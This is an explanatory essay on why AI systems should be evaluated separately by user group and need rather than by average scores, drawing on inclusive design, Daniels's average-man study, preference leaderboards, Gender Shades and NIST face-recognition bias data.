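# Evaluating AI systems by user need and user group instead of by average

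## Aggregate scores, disaggregated evaluation and inclusive design

Disaggregated evaluation, which has older precedents in medicine, means measuring and reporting an AI system's performance separately for different sets of users. Inclusive design, which comes from product design, means making mainstream products usable by as many people as possible, across their differing needs. Both are relevant because people usually judge AI systems by an average, and a system can score well on average while failing nearly everyone who has a particular need. For example, a voice assistant may fail people who stammer, or an AI system may fail blind people who use a screen reader, which is software that reads a display aloud.

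### How an AI system gets its score

An evaluator starts with a test set, such as questions with known answers or recordings with correct transcripts. The system produces an output for each item, and a metric turns the outputs into numbers. The simplest metric gives 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. For speech recognition, the usual metric is word error rate, the number of words the system got wrong, dropped or added, divided by the number of words the speaker said. The evaluator then summarizes the results for the whole test set as one number, usually a mean, called the aggregate score. With the 1-or-0 metric, the aggregate score is accuracy. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly, an accuracy of 86%.

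Hardly anyone cares about the specific questions in a benchmark for their own sake. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, separates two things that people may mean by an accuracy score. These are benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. The distinction is useful, but neither measure accounts for who is asking.

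The same holds for the composite scores that now rank the leading models. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes an Intelligence Index built from nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). The firm describes the suite as primarily text-based and in English, and it reports results for speech input and other languages separately. The weights reflect a judgement about which tasks matter, and none is tied to a kind of user, so readers can't tell from the index how well a model works for someone who dictates or writes in Bangla.

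Users do have weights, though, in any test set whose items come from people or stand for them. Suppose a test set has n items, of which n_A belong to group A and n_B to group B, a group being a set of users who share a stated characteristic such as age or first language. Write m_A and m_B for the mean score on each group's items. The total score on group A's items is then n_A × m_A, and likewise for B. Adding the totals and dividing by n gives:

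overall mean = (n_A / n) × m_A + (n_B / n) × m_B

For any number of groups, the overall mean is a weighted sum of the group means, as long as each item belongs to exactly one group. Each group's weight is its share of the test set. These weights often result from who happened to be in the data rather than from a deliberate choice, and they may be far from the groups' shares among the people who will use the system.

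*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard illustration. A test set has 90 items from group A and 10 from group B, and the system gets every A item right and every B item wrong. Its accuracy is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% = 90%, even though it never works for group B. The same system would score 50% on a test set with 50 items from each group, and 99% on one with 99 items from A and one from B.

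The weights also affect which group's errors developers have reason to fix. With a 90/10 mix, a gain of one percentage point in accuracy for group A raises the aggregate by 0.9 points, while the same gain for group B raises it by 0.1. A team that tunes its system to the aggregate therefore benefits nine times as much from the improvement for group A.

Other metrics behave similarly, with some differences. If an evaluator pools all the words in a set of recordings to compute one word error rate, each group's weight is its share of the words, so people who talk more count for more. Root-mean-square error, a common metric for numerical predictions, does not split into a weighted sum, but its square does.

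### Disaggregated evaluation

The remedy is to compute and publish a separate score for each group. In the 90/10 example, the report would show 100% for A and 0% for B, a gap of 100 percentage points. Barocas and colleagues define a disaggregated evaluation as one in which testers assess and report performance separately for different groups of people, such as those based on race and gender. They call the idea conceptually simple but spend most of their paper on the design choices that complicate it. The same calculation works if evaluators divide users by need instead, meaning something a person requires of a system to use it successfully, such as operation without sight.

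Medicine took up separate reporting earlier, but slowly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had worried since the early 1980s that drugs might act differently in people of different age, sex or race, and in 1988 it issued guidance on looking for such differences. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, then studied the drugs approved from 1988 through 1991. It found that sponsors often had not checked whether women responded differently from men, even when their trials had enrolled enough women to do so. The FDA's own review found inconsistent subgroup analysis in about half of cases. The FDA therefore made separate reporting mandatory in *Investigational New Drug Applications and New Drug Applications* (1998), which requires companies applying to market a new drug to present effectiveness and safety data by gender, age and race.

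That obligation covers only data that the company has already collected, and it does not require anyone to enrol more patients from any group. One commenter on the draft called it "relatively meaningless" for this reason. Another objected that slicing the data would produce false positives, differences that arise by chance and look real. The FDA granted that many trials include too few patients from some subgroups for a statistically rigorous comparison. Anyone who disaggregates the results of an AI test also has to deal with false positives and small subgroups.

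The requirement remains in place, though FDA's *Modification of Certain Terminology in Title 21* (2026) proposes replacing "gender" with "sex" in these and many other provisions, a change the agency describes as editorial. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, separately requires researchers to carry out valid analyses by sex and by race or ethnicity in what it defines as phase 3 trials. NIH (2026) reminded researchers of this rule in September.

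In AI, disaggregated evaluation began with face recognition. According to Barocas and colleagues, researchers have been reporting results separately since the early 2000s, both by conditions such as pose and lighting and by race, gender and age. NIST had tested commercial face recognition for decades and published aggregate error rates, but it didn't run its first disaggregated evaluation of such products until 2019. By then the Gender Shades study of commercial gender classifiers had made the method widely known. The method has since spread well beyond face analysis. One team ran six object-recognition systems on photographs of household objects from fifty countries, and all six were substantially less accurate on images from lower-income countries and households.

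### Inclusive design

Inclusive designers instead start with the people a product excludes and ask what about the product excludes them. The term "inclusive design" has several definitions, which overlap but differ slightly.

The British definition of inclusive design comes from engineering. John Clarkson of Cambridge and Roger Coleman of the Royal College of Art drafted the wording that entered a British Standard, BS 7000-6, in 2005. The University of Cambridge's *Inclusive design* records the definition as mainstream products and services that people "with the widest range of abilities within the widest range of situations" can use without special adaptation. The word "mainstream" matters because, as Waller, Bradley and colleagues (2015) report in *Making the case for inclusive design*, most companies they worked with had started from the view that ordinary products are for fully able customers,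 while a separate department looks after disabled ones. They reply that ability varies continuously. Someone with slight arthritis and slight long-sightedness may meet no definition of disability and still struggle with a product that demands good eyes and nimble fingers. One of their examples is the 1999 Ford Focus, whose middle heater knob was larger than its neighbours so that drivers could tell the controls apart without looking down.

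Waller and colleagues want a company to plan a range of products that together give "the best possible coverage of diversity". They do not think one product must suit everybody, and they accept that some people will need specialist equipment.

*Visualising the number of people who cannot perform tasks* (Waller, Bradley and colleagues, 2013) counts a product as excluding a person if any one of that person's capabilities falls short of what the product demands in real conditions. A mobile phone demands enough sight to read the screen and enough dexterity to press the keys, so it excludes someone who cannot see the screen, even if their dexterity is superb. The weakest match between capability and demand determines the result, whereas in an aggregate score strong results offset weak ones.

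The Inclusive Design Research Centre (IDRC) at OCAD University in Toronto uses a broader definition. IDRC's *What is inclusive design?* covers human diversity in ability, language, culture, gender, age and other differences. IDRC's *Celebrating 25 Years* defines disability as a mismatch between what a person needs and the design of a product, system or service. It gives the example of an audio-only lecture. A blind student may follow the lecture well, and is in that setting less disabled than a student who has not done the background reading or is not fluent in the language. Inclusive Design Guide's *Disability as Mismatch* adds the example of an app that works only by drag-and-drop, which fails both a screen-reader user and a person with a broken wrist.

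The IDRC concludes that nobody can tell whether something is accessible without knowing the user, the context and the goal. If that is right, a single accessibility score for a whole product has the same weakness as a single accuracy score for a whole test set.

IDRC's *The Three Dimensions of Inclusive Design, Part Two* argues that the larger the data set behind a design decision, the more likely unusual needs are to disappear, because the statistics pull the design towards the mean. It proposes bringing people who cannot use the current design into the team, and counting a design as successful when it meets the outlying needs the team has identified. It says such a design will also work better for people with more typical needs. These claims are plausible, but they rest on one practitioner's 38 years of experience, and the piece offers no measurements to support them.

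Microsoft brought the idea of mismatch into the software industry, and in its manual it thanks the IDRC's director, Jutta Treviranus, first among outside contributors. Microsoft's *Inclusive 101* traces exclusion to "mismatched interactions" between people and their surroundings, which can be permanent, temporary or situational. A person with one arm, a person with an injured wrist and a parent holding a baby all need to work a device with one hand. Microsoft counts about 26,000 people a year in the United States who lose the use of an upper limb, and more than 20 million when temporary and situational cases are included. The larger figure counts people who share a limitation, but a test would have to show whether a design made for the person with one arm also serves the other two.

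There is some dispute over how far inclusive design differs from universal design, which developed in architecture and the disability rights movement. *Disability data futures* (Newman-Griffis, Swenor and colleagues, 2024) cites North Carolina State University's definition of universal design, under which products and environments should be "usable by all people, to the greatest extent possible", with little need for adaptation. The definition is accompanied by seven principles, including tolerance for error and low physical effort. It is very close to the British Standard's definition of inclusive design, and *History of inclusive design in the UK* treats "inclusive design", "universal design" and the European "design for all" as regional names for the same thing.

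Cambridge and Toronto distinguish the terms differently. Waller and colleagues write that the terms mean the same thing for a website or a public building, where the intended users are everybody, but that for consumer products an inclusive designer picks a target population and designs for it. In an account of its own achievements, the University of Cambridge also credits its engineers with metrics of inclusivity, which it says the "more aspirational" rival approaches lacked. The IDRC in Toronto bases its distinction on the flexibility of digital products. An architect has to find one entrance that suits everyone, while software can offer each person a different design, which the centre calls "one-size-fits-one". On this view, if a chatbot can speak its answers to one user and print them in large type for another, an evaluator should check whether each person can reach a configuration that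 works, which a test of the default settings alone would miss.

Accessibility compliance means that a product satisfies a written list of requirements. Microsoft distinguishes accessibility, which it calls an attribute, from inclusive design, which it calls a method, and says the method is not a process for meeting every accessibility standard. Newman-Griffis and colleagues complain that organisations that address disability at all often stop at minimum access requirements. A chatbot's web page might label every button correctly for a screen reader while the chatbot still tells a blind user to click the green icon on the left.

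### The fairness question and the coverage question

Two questions recur in this field, and people often conflate them. The fairness question is whether a system works equally well for different groups. Barocas and colleagues address this question, but they add that unequal performance is only one kind of unfairness, and that output that demeans or stereotypes people is another. The coverage question is whose needs a system fails to meet. The IDRC has its designers ask this at every round of work, phrased as "who is still missing?"

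A made-up case shows how the answers can differ. A bank tests a chatbot on 200 customers, 100 whose first language is English and 100 whose first language is not. Ten people in each group use a screen reader. The bank's threshold for counting a customer as served is that they can complete a payment without help. In version 1, the payment button has no label that a screen reader can read, so all 20 screen-reader users fail and everyone else succeeds. Version 2 adds a label, but only in English. All ten screen-reader users in the first group can now pay, and four of the ten in the second.

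| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Served, English as first language | 90 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Served, another first language | 90 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| Served, screen-reader users | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Performance gap between the language groups | 0 points | 6 points |
| Coverage (share of all customers served) | 90% | 97% |

Version 1 is fairer across languages because it has no gap between them, but version 2 has clearly better coverage and leaves no customer worse off.

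If the bank had compared screen-reader users with everyone else, it would have found a gap of 100 points in version 1 and 30 in version 2, so version 2 would have been better on both fairness and coverage. That is a good reason to divide users by need. Fairness and coverage would still be separate questions, because fairness compares users with one another and coverage compares each user with a threshold. A chatbot that failed all 200 customers would show no gap however the bank divided them. The bank could also close the language gap in version 2 by removing the English label it had added.

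## Why an average can describe no actual user

The average user, whom designers often have in mind, may not exist. People differ on many dimensions, such as height, eyesight and vocabulary. Few are near the middle on all of them at once, though finding out how few takes measurement and arithmetic. A product fitted to the middle will therefore fit few people unless it tolerates enough variation.

### Quetelet's average man

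Adolphe Quetelet (1796–1874), a Belgian astronomer and statistician, came up with the idea of the average man. Astronomers measured a star's position many times, got slightly different answers and took the mean, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. *Quetelet and the emergence of the behavioral sciences* (Jahoda, 2015) describes how Quetelet applied this method to human populations in an 1835 book. He treated the differences between people like measurement errors.

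Repeated measurements of a star's position all estimate one true value, but the heights of different people do not. In *Statut de la Dispersion*, Armatte (2010) regards the step from observing one object repeatedly to observing different individuals as an important moment in the history of statistics, and says that Quetelet founded his "social physics" by allowing the two kinds of mean to be confused.

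According to Jahoda, Quetelet first called the average man a fictitious entity, but later treated him as a real type and as the most moral and most beautiful of men. Even so, he didn't think the mean described any particular person. He compared it to a target that archers have hit all around but perhaps never in the middle. He also said that nobody could apply his averages to an individual, just as nobody could use a mortality table to find out when one person will die.

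### Daniels's airmen

Gilbert Daniels, a lieutenant at the US Air Force's Aero Medical Laboratory, checked whether any real man was average. In *The "Average Man"?* (Daniels, 1952), he chose ten body measurements useful for designing clothing from a 1950 survey of 4,063 flying personnel. He counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if his value was within about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely values spread) of the mean, which for height meant roughly 174 to 178 cm. This definition was generous, since it included 25–30% of the men on most measurements and usually spanned at least a full clothing size.

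Daniels then applied the ten measurements one after another, dropping every man who was outside the range. The last column of the table gives the number who would have remained if the measurements were independent, meaning that a man's result on one did not help predict his result on another. This number is calculated by multiplying the shares of men who were average on each measurement alone.

| Measurement | Men remaining | Expected if independent |
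|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 73 | 22 |
| Torso circumference | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh circumference | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 0 | 0.01 |

No man was average on all ten. Daniels also looked at 100 further measurements of one of the two men who had passed nine steps, and only 62 of those measurements were in the middle 40% of the population.

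Later writers often tell this as a story about cockpits. For example, *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design* (Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues, 2022) links the study to a run of crashes in badly fitting aircraft. Daniels doesn't mention crashes and says only that measurements relevant to cockpits would have given much the same result.

The arithmetic makes his result unsurprising. If 30% of people are near the middle on each of ten independent dimensions, the share near the middle on all ten is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about 6 in a million. Body measurements are correlated, since tall men tend to have long arms, so the actual numbers in the table fall more slowly than the expected ones. If all ten measurements were perfectly correlated, the same 30% of men would be near the middle on every one. But even with a correlation of 0.5 between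 every pair of ten normally distributed measurements, only about 47 people in a million would be in the middle 30% on all of them.

When Pettys-Baker and colleagues repeated the exercise on modern data with a slightly wider range, three of 6,068 US military personnel were average on all ten measurements, as were none of 2,391 civilians. So average people do exist, at a rate of perhaps one in 2,000. (The paper extrapolates to 387 million people worldwide, but this is a slip: 0.049% of 7.9 billion is about 3.9 million.)

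### From rare averages to poor fit

A product can still fit most of its users when few of them are average. Daniels gives the example of a doorway. One built to about average height would make roughly half of the airmen stoop, while one built for a man of 6 feet 1 inch would let 95% of them walk through upright, even though few of them are of average height.

A product that accommodates a wide range of people on each dimension can still exclude many of them if it makes many demands. Moroney and Smith (1972), in *Empirical Reduction in Potential User Population*, examined 13 cockpit-related measurements of 1,547 US naval aviators. Designers commonly aimed to accommodate everyone from the 5th to the 95th percentile on each measurement, but 52.6% of the aviators were outside those limits on at least one. With limits at the 3rd and 98th percentiles, the figure was 32.3%. Designers had assumed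 that the first limits would exclude only 10% of people, which would be true only if the same people were outside the limits on every measurement.

Correlation between the measurements reduced the share of aviators excluded here too, since 13 independent measurements with the narrower limits would have excluded about 75%. The limits on sitting height alone excluded 152 aviators. Seated eye height, which has a correlation of 0.93 with sitting height, excluded only 57 more. Reach, with a correlation of 0.38, excluded a further 110. Moroney and Smith did not test anyone in a cockpit, so some of those outside the limits might have managed in practice.

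The same reasoning applies to software. Suppose 95% of people can hear a voice assistant, 95% can speak clearly enough for it and 95% can follow its menus. The assistant serves 95% of people if the same 5% fail at all three steps, but only 85% if a different 5% fail at each. An evaluator can't tell which is the case from the three separate figures.

### The human starburst

Treviranus, the IDRC's director, makes a similar argument about needs in general. In an essay for the IDRC, she says that the needs of any group of people form a "starburst" when plotted in three dimensions. About 80% of the points fall in the central 20% of the space, and the other 20% scatter across the rest, increasingly far apart. Mass-produced goods suit people in the center because most customers are there, while people at the edge pay more for less reliable products. In University Affairs' *The tyranny of the average*,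 she says the data come from several decades of asking people what they need "to thrive and participate fully".

The proportions are an illustration, not a published measurement. Neither essay reports how many people answered, how Treviranus turned their answers into coordinates or where the space ends. The IDRC essay also equates the starburst with a normal distribution and with the Pareto principle, which began as an observation that 20% of Italians owned 80% of the land. A normal distribution has no such property. It has no outer edge either, so "20% of the space" is undefined until someone chooses one. With three independent, normally distributed needs, the central fifth of the space holds about 62% of people if the edge is 3 standard deviations from the centre and 96% if it is 5.

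The more dimensions people vary along, the fewer of them are close to the average. In a normal distribution, 68% of people are within one standard deviation of the centre in one dimension, 20% in three, and about 0.02% in ten. The centre is still the densest point, but it has so little space around it that almost nobody is there. If human needs varied in this way along many dimensions, there would be no well-served 80% in the middle.

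People's needs may not vary in this way. Many are rare and either present or absent, such as the need for a screen reader. If each of ten unrelated needs affects 2% of people, 82% of people have none of them, a group that resembles Treviranus's core. With fifty such needs, only 36% have none. The size of the core depends on which needs the analyst counts and how common they are.

Part of Treviranus's argument does not depend on the 80/20 figures or on her separate objection that statistical findings are wrong about outliers. People with unusual needs often differ from one another as much as from the majority, so a single alternative version for "everyone else" is unlikely to serve them all. Ordinary samples also tend to miss them. In *The Importance of Peripheral Vision*, Treviranus argues that revealing every threat to a plan takes an enormous number of average people, but only a few who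 live at the margins. Sampling arithmetic supports her. If one user in 200 has some need, a random sample of 100 users has a 61% chance of including nobody who has it, while a tester who deliberately recruits one such person may find the problem the same day. She also says that planning from the edge costs less in the long run, but she gives no cost data.

### Averaged preferences

Developers often compare chatbots by showing people two responses and asking which is better. Arumugam, Dong and Van Roy (2023) object in *Inclusive Artificial Intelligence* that ranking systems by average approval in this way assumes that people want the same thing.

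Arumugam and colleagues give an example in which two-thirds of people prefer response 1 to a certain prompt and one-third prefer response 2. System A gives response 1 two-thirds of the time and response 2 one-third of the time, while system B always gives response 1. If a coin toss settles ties, a randomly chosen judge picks B five times in nine. They prove more generally that for any system, there is another that gives one fixed response to each prompt and wins at least as often on average. Developers who select for approval therefore have a reason to remove variety. The paper proposes scoring each system on the probability it assigned to whichever response the judge chose. Under this scoring, B fails if even one judge prefers response 2, because B assigned that response zero probability.

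B is still the better choice for someone who reads only one response, because it pleases 67% of people, compared with 56% for A. When users can ask again, A is better, because 87% of the people who prefer response 2 would get it from A within five attempts and none would ever get it from B.

Public leaderboards have the same problem. On Arena (formerly LMArena), users vote between responses from two unnamed models. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model one quality score. The predicted probability that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their scores, so it is the same for every voter.

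*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single ranking can hide whether its top models suit everyone or only a majority. In one imaginary population, 60% of people rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and 40% rank them in exactly the reverse order. In a second population, tastes are more mixed, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c. The votes for each pair of models are identical in the two populations, so Bradley–Terry ranks a, b and c at the top in both. If users try only those three, everyone in the second population finds their favourite, but 40% of the first population see only the three models they like least.

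Evidence on how much real users disagree is mixed. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models and found that votes agreed much more within a language than across languages. Grok 4, in the top five overall, came last among votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. The paper also reports that five rankings together fit 96% of votes to within a set margin, against 21% for the single global ranking. This comparison exaggerates the disagreement because a vote counts if any of the five rankings fits it, and by that measure a confident ranking and its exact reverse would together fit every vote.

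Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, computed a separate ranking for each of 115 active Arena users. The average correlation with the global ranking was 0.43 with the Elo rating method and 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry method. Each user had submitted only about 59 different queries on average, while the 20 models form 190 possible pairs, so the individual rankings would be noisy even if everyone had the same taste. The large gap between the two methods also suggests that much of the result is noise.

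*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) has much better data, from 23,404 people in the US and UK who compared 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second and tenth in the same age groups. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so small differences in taste could move them several places. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still the clear overall winner, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model.

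### When an average is the right number

An air force ordering cloth for 4,063 uniforms can multiply the average amount per man by 4,063 and get the right total, even though no man is average. Similarly, the mean score over a representative sample estimates the expected result for a randomly chosen user, however much users differ. Multiplying that score by the number of users gives the expected number of successes.

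Averages also need less data. If a system works for 80% of users, a test with 1,000 of them has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. If those users are split into ten groups of 100, the margin for each group is about 8 points. A buyer can also rank any set of systems by their averages. With separate scores, one system may do better for some groups and another for the rest, so the buyer has to decide whose results count for more.

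This defence holds when the test sample resembles the people who will use the system and the decision concerns a total, or one choice that everyone has to share. The buyer must also accept that gains for some users make up for losses to others. If one system is better for every group, the buyer doesn't have to accept this trade-off, because any weighting of the groups produces the same winner. Gemini 2.5 Pro came fairly close to being better for every group. It ranked first among older users in both countries, though young Americans preferred Magistral Medium.

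The defence fails when all the failures fall on the same people and the decision concerns them. Version 1 of the bank's chatbot worked for 90% of customers but for none who used a screen reader. Suppose a rival chatbot also completes 90% of payments but fails at random, so 99% of customers succeed within two attempts. A customer chosen at random has a 90% chance of paying at the first attempt with either chatbot, but a customer who uses a screen reader has no chance with the bank's, and she can't learn that from the average.

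## Dividing users into groups

An evaluator who wants a score for each group must first decide how to divide the users. Groups can be based on a social category such as race or gender, an observable property such as skin tone, glasses or accent, or a circumstance such as language, income or device. The choice affects what the evaluator can conclude from a gap between scores and how often users end up in the wrong group.

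### Social categories, properties and circumstances

Race and gender are social constructs whose categories differ between countries and periods. Barocas and colleagues still see good reason to test by them, because they define some of the most disadvantaged groups in society, and a system that fails these groups may compound an existing injustice. Discrimination law uses the same categories, so a regulator asking whether a product disadvantages women needs a score for women. But such scores rarely explain why a system fails a group. Cameras record light and microphones record sound, so a gap between racial groups must arise through something else, such as skin tone, dialect or the lighting in the photographs.

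Observable properties are closer than social categories to the cause of a failure. If a face recognition system fails on people with glasses, its developer can collect more photographs of people with glasses. But someone has to decide how short hair must be to count as short, and evaluators can learn little about men or women from a result for short-haired people. Evaluators also use some properties as proxies (stand-ins) for social categories, such as skin tone for race, and these proxies may be poor. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, Black and white people can differ in facial structure as well as skin tone, and researchers do not yet know which aspects of appearance account for the gaps in face recognition. Skin tone is also hard to judge from a photograph because lighting changes how it looks.

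Circumstances are often the easiest to establish, since the system's logs may contain the phone model and language setting. They also suggest remedies, such as testing on cheaper phones. However, circumstances change. The same person may use a new laptop at work and an old phone at home, so the evaluator is comparing sessions rather than people. A gap in results between cheap and expensive phones could also come from the microphones or from differences between the phones' owners.

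### Errors in assigning people to groups

An evaluator can take group membership from official records, ask people, or infer it from how they look or sound. Records can conflict with a person's own account, for instance when someone doesn't identify with the gender on their birth certificate. Asking avoids that problem but is usually impossible with photographs taken from the web. Inference always produces some errors, and it labels people without their consent.

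Random errors make gaps look smaller. Suppose a system is right for 95% of group A and 75% of group B, a gap of 20 points. The test has 900 people from A and 100 from B, and the labellers put 10% of each group in the other one. The people labelled B are now 90 real members of B and 90 members of A, so their score is 85%. The score for those labelled A barely moves, and the measured gap is just under 10 points. In general:

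measured gap = true gap × (1 − a − b)

Here a is the share of people labelled A who really belong to B, and b is the share of people labelled B who really belong to A. Mislabelling affects small groups most, because even a low error rate in a large group puts many of its members in the small one.

The formula assumes that the mislabelled people are typical of their real group, which they may not be. Suppose a gender classifier mistakes short-haired women for men, and the people labelling the test photographs do the same. The evaluator then counts the classifier's errors as correct answers and leaves these women out of the women's score. Labelling errors can also create a gap between groups. If a labeller marks speakers as having a strong accent whenever he struggles to understand them, speech recognition will probably appear to do worse on strong accents, even if the actual cause is background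 noise.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known disaggregated evaluation in AI, dealt with several of these problems in its design. It tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph of their face. It reported results for intersectional groups, which are defined by two or more characteristics at once, in this case gender and skin tone.

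Buolamwini and Gebru first looked at two existing test sets, and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of Adience. Women with darker skin were only 4.4% of IJB-A, or 22 people out of 500. They therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had high proportions of women and their populations were towards opposite ends of the range of skin tones. Parliamentarians were convenient because they are public figures whose portraits are available under permissive licences.

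Buolamwini and Gebru labelled skin tone instead of race because skin tone varies widely within a racial category, racial categories differ between countries, and default camera settings favour lighter skin. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess the risk of skin cancer. The scale is skewed towards lighter skin, since three of its six types can apply to people perceived as white, which leaves coarse categories for most of the world. Buolamwini, Gebru and a third annotator labelled each portrait, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. Because an annotator working from a photograph can easily be one type out, Buolamwini and Gebru then merged types I to III into "lighter" and types IV to VI into "darker", so that such an error matters only between types III and IV. The annotators labelled gender from names, titles and appearance, and used only two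 categories because the software did.

In April and May 2017, the authors ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. These were the error rates:

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker skin | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter skin | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
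| Women with darker skin | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Men with darker skin | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Women with lighter skin | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Men with lighter skin | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Women with darker skin were 21% of the people in the test but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors. (The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would be the share of the software's "female" or "male" answers that were wrong. That definition does not fit the 61–72% figure. The numbers make sense as the share of each group that the software misclassified.)

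Skin tone and continent nearly coincide in this test set, since only about 19 of the 609 Europeans had darker skin. The African portraits also tended to have lower resolution and more variation in pose, so poor photographs could have explained the result. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South Africans, whose portraits were of consistently good quality and who included 91 people with lighter skin. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the women with darker skin and no one else in this subset. Only 27 of the South Africans were women with lighter skin, so the true error rate for that group could still be as high as about 10%. But the product also made no errors on about 190 men with darker skin, so it is unlikely that either photo quality or skin tone alone explains the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that facial geometry or ways of presenting gender that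 were rare in the training data may have contributed.

According to Barocas and colleagues, follow-up work showed that the study led the three companies to address the gaps. IBM later announced that it would leave face analysis and recognition altogether, and Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to US police departments. Press coverage also contributed to calls for legislation. It is hard to say how much of this came from the study alone, but few evaluations have affected the products they tested as much.

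### Face recognition since Gender Shades

Face recognition software checks whether two photographs show the same person, which is a different task from guessing someone's gender. It computes a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a cut-off. It can miss a true match (a false negative) or match two different people (a false positive).

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, reports false positives and false negatives for the face recognition products that companies submit. To measure false positives, NIST compares portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Two sexes, five age groups and five regions make 50 intersectional groups. NIST sets each product's cut-off so that the product wrongly matches about one pair in 33,000 overall.

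The Federation of American Scientists reports that the best-performing product had a false positive rate of about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. The rate for West African women over 65 was 358 times higher, or around 2%. Across the ten best products, the average false positive rate was about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for those aged 20 to 35. False negatives vary much less between groups. NIST attributes their variation largely to photography, such as underexposed dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for a very tall person, while false positives differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent.

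The 358-fold figure needs some caution because it compares the best and worst of 50 groups, and picking the extremes of noisy estimates exaggerates the spread. NIST also uses country of birth as a proxy for race, which works better for some countries than others, and countries differ in cameras and record-keeping. If a visa office files one person under two names, a correct match between the two photographs counts as a false positive. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told the Federation that the difference between racial groups in practice is a factor of about 1.5. He offered no public data and has an interest in the answer, so NIST's figures deserve more weight, but the size of the gap depends on how one measures it.

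Overall accuracy has improved a great deal, and the absolute gaps between groups have shrunk. The ratios between groups have fallen since 2018 for some developers' products and risen for others. Grother (2026), a NIST evaluator, said in the June 2026 talk *Face Recognition* that false positive rates still depend on demographics for most submitted products. He also showed why this matters for searches of a large database. In his example, a fifth of the people in a database belong to a group with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, and the rest belong to a group with a rate of 1 in 10 million. If the police run 1,000 searches for people from each group, they get about 200 false matches in the first group and 8 in the second.

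The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the software that British police forces use to search the Police National Database, and the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) appeared that December. At one of the lower settings, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the software produced false positives in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, with a particularly high rate for Black women. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* noted that this was an old version. The software's maker said that later upgrades had greatly reduced the bias, though upgrades do little for people whom police search for with the old version. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement with "no statistically significant" bias, which could mean that the gap was small or that the test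 was too small to detect it.

### Why single factors can mislead

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw argued that the experiences of Black women differ from those of women overall and of Black people overall. An AI system's test scores can differ in the same way. For example, a system tested on four groups of equal size might be right for 80% of women with darker skin, 100% of men with darker skin, 100% of women with lighter skin and 80% of men with lighter skin. Its accuracy would then be 90% for women, for men, for people with darker skin and for people with lighter skin, so a report by gender and a report by skin tone would both show no gap.

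In Gender Shades, the single factors showed gaps but gave a wrong idea of who was affected. Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% on darker skin, which suggests that it worked badly for men with darker skin, but its error rate for them was lower than for men with lighter skin. In the NIST results, the largest average ratio for a single factor is 23, but the three factors multiply. Their combined ratio is about 307 (23 × 4.6 × 2.9), close to the 358-fold difference between the extreme groups.

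A single-factor score limits how high the error rate can be for an intersectional group. Microsoft's product misclassified 10.7% of women, and 48% of the women had darker skin. If all of those errors had been on women with darker skin, their error rate would have been about 22%. Their actual rate was 20.8%. The limit is of little use for small groups, because even a high error rate in a small group has little effect on the single-factor score.

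Barocas and colleagues therefore recommend reporting scores for both single-factor and intersectional groups. The difficulty is the number of groups. Suppose an evaluator records whether each user has each of six abilities, such as seeing a screen or speaking clearly, along with four age bands, three genders and five languages. The number of combinations, or cells, is:

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 3,840

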